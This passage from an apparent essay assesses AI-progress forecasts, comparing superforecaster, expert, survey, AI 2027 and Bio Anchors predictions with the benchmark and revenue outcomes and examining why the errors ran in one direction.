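| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

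If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' numbers a 1-in-500 chance. But faster AI progress would make all four more likely. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the joint chance could be as high as the lowest number in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' miss could therefore be one moderately unlikely surprise, but that explanation is less plausible for the superforecasters' miss.

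Over all 38 questions in the tournament, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected more of climate technology, which made them less accurate on that subject. The median superforecaster predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and so did the median of everyone's forecasts. A commissioner could usefully add that rule to the log as a third competitor.

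Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had seen a similar pattern in benchmark forecasts he collected from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the results the most. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the results.

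#### Forecasts for 2025

Another group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI checked the predictions of 421 respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
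| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Cybench was the worst miss. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

The forecasters were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure gives a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the gap. More thoughtful respondents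 could have avoided this error only by checking the starting figure.

#### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75% using newer data. OpenAI's revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen 2.5 points by mid-2025, far less than the 13 points the scenario predicted.

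The 65% figure depends on choices such as averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, or 84% using the median, but Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they think that is a worse indicator. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their misleading graph, so a supporter and a critic could each cite an accurate figure.

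The scenario depicted the forecasters' mode, not their median, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were too aggressive. They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

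#### Eighteen months, four kinds of forecaster

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it. The company leaders were a little too optimistic, as most of what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

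| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
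| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most. However, the AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd expected 32% a year later. "Almost everyone" is too strong for that benchmark, because a group with short timelines got it right. Todd may also have erred in the other direction on revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

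### Errors in the same direction

If eight forecasters each had an even chance of guessing too low, and their errors were independent, all eight would guess too low only once in 256 times. When all the forecasters in a field err in the same direction, a reviewer should suspect that they share an assumption.

Todd identifies one such assumption. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the older one. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. A critic who also assumed the midpoint would have made the same error, and so would not have objected to it. Todd had also been slow to appreciate that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts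 were more accurate, which is some evidence that he had found the right causes.

The errors may also have causes other than shared assumptions. One unexpected advance can raise scores on mathematics, coding and science together, so forecasters who miss it get many questions wrong for the same reason. A survey can give every respondent the same outdated figure, as the AI Digest's did. Forecasters may prefer being wrong alongside respected peers to being wrong alone. The period matters too, because eighteen months of unusually fast progress will make the most bullish forecasters look better than they are, including company leaders who had commercial reasons to be bullish. General pessimism about technology is a poor explanation, at least for the 2022 tournament, because the same participants expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

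A commissioner can test a suspected assumption by checking whether forecasters who rejected it did better. If they made the same error, something else caused it.

### From benchmark scores to the milestone

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing AI panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century, and the superforecasters gave 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a strong professional at nearly every kind of desk work. An expert who underestimated the growth of time horizons could conclude that 2050 is too late or that time horizons have little to do with AGI, and the forecast's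 score doesn't favour either conclusion.

In Epoch AI's data, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean, and Epoch AI considers this disagreement a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views of long-run risk. A log will better distinguish a forecaster's view from a critic's if its entries track outcomes close to the milestone, such as how often an AI company's agents finish real staff tasks.

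Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that will not resolve for decades. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. It encourages effort, but a group that shares a mistake will still score well. Reviewers can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other without waiting for the questions to resolve. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some superforecasters must have contradicted themselves.

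Forecasters with a good record on technology may be less reliable about the political conditions their forecasts depend on, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021 and judged that the technical ones held up while most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

The scorers are often forecasters themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and Todd graded himself. Epoch AI wrote its check with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which ran the survey. Cotra, whose forecasts others rely on, came third in that survey. These people know the questions best, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet and the averages they thought were worse. It would still be better to choose the averaging method before the results come in and have an outsider apply it. The scorers'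 work also needs review. titotal found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed answers to a question about what its panel would later conclude, and the institute revised its report.

### Bio Anchors and its critics

One input to Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* has since been scored. The report estimated a median arrival date for transformative AI in the early 2050s by comparing how much computing power it would take to train such a system with how much a company could afford.

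Cotra estimated the first quantity from biology. One estimate assumed a model about as large as the human brain, with 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, when GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that training such a model would take about 10³⁰ operations multiplied by a "horizon", which is how long the model has to wait to learn whether an action worked. The horizon is a second for a slot machine and perhaps ten years for a new company. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Another estimate used all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra combined these estimates in a weighted average.

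For the second quantity, she projected spending, the price of chips and algorithmic progress, which together give the growth of effective compute.

#### The parameter that failed

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Cotra and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

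The retrospective describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. A simplified calculation with constant growth shows how much each correction matters:

| Assumption about methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed halves every 2–3 years (Cotra) | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| It halves every 16 months (her main source) | 4.7 times | 18 years |
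| It falls to a third every year (Epoch AI) | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| The same, with actual growth in computing power | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Cotra assumed a slower rate of improvement than her main source reported because that rate came from a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She reasoned that researchers could work on such a task directly, while nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure improvements on it. But the narrow task had become easy, and later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

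#### What the critics attacked

Many critics criticized the anchors, which were the strangest part of the report but had little effect on the date it forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the date.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. Brains run on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that AI would differ from a brain in how it uses computation, just as it does in how it uses energy, so the brain's total computation was irrelevant. He also noted that the predicted date was thirty years after the forecast's publication, matching an old joke about AI forecasts, and suspected that adjustable inputs had helped produce that result.

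Yudkowsky singled out algorithmic progress among the forecast's inputs and ran it backwards. If the computation needed halves every two or three years, then methods from 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He thought that absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train deep networks. It was a good test, and it pointed towards faster progress. But he offered no better rate, because he thought nobody could graph the growth of knowledge. He expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant, and guessed that systems built like GPT-3 would level off not far beyond it. He was right that the forecast's date was too late but largely wrong about the reason, since progress came mostly from scaling up and improving the existing approach.

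The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mainly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. In passing, he quoted Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and asked how far to trust that part. Hobbhahn went furthest, with his faster rate and 2036 median, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. Several critics had therefore named the parameter that failed, but only after Cotra had named it herself.

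#### Would a red team have helped?

A red team that compared how far each input could move the date with how much time Cotra had spent on it would have identified algorithmic progress almost immediately. It would then have found very little evidence about it. Using her main source's figure unadjusted makes the simplified date only about four years earlier. The faster estimates for language models came later, so a careful team in 2020 could have defended a somewhat earlier median, but not today's median.

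A red-team review could have done more to test the early end of the range, since dates as early as the current median had less than a 10% chance in the model. A team required to argue for an early date as well as a late one would have had to consider what happens if methods improve twice as fast. If the team had been told only to find reasons for doubt, it might have criticized the anchors like everyone else.

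*Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, on another input to Cotra's forecast, her estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of AI in 2020. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wondered whether everyone had missed this. At the growth rate Cotra expected, a gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude would take four and a half years.

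Nobody can yet score the forecast date, because AGI hasn't arrived. The retrospective calls the 2050s implausible by comparison with what forecasters believe now. The growth of effective compute can be scored, because people have since measured it. If a critic in 2020 had recorded a prediction that the computation needed for a given result would halve in under a year, Cotra could have checked it against language models within a few years, decades before her median date.
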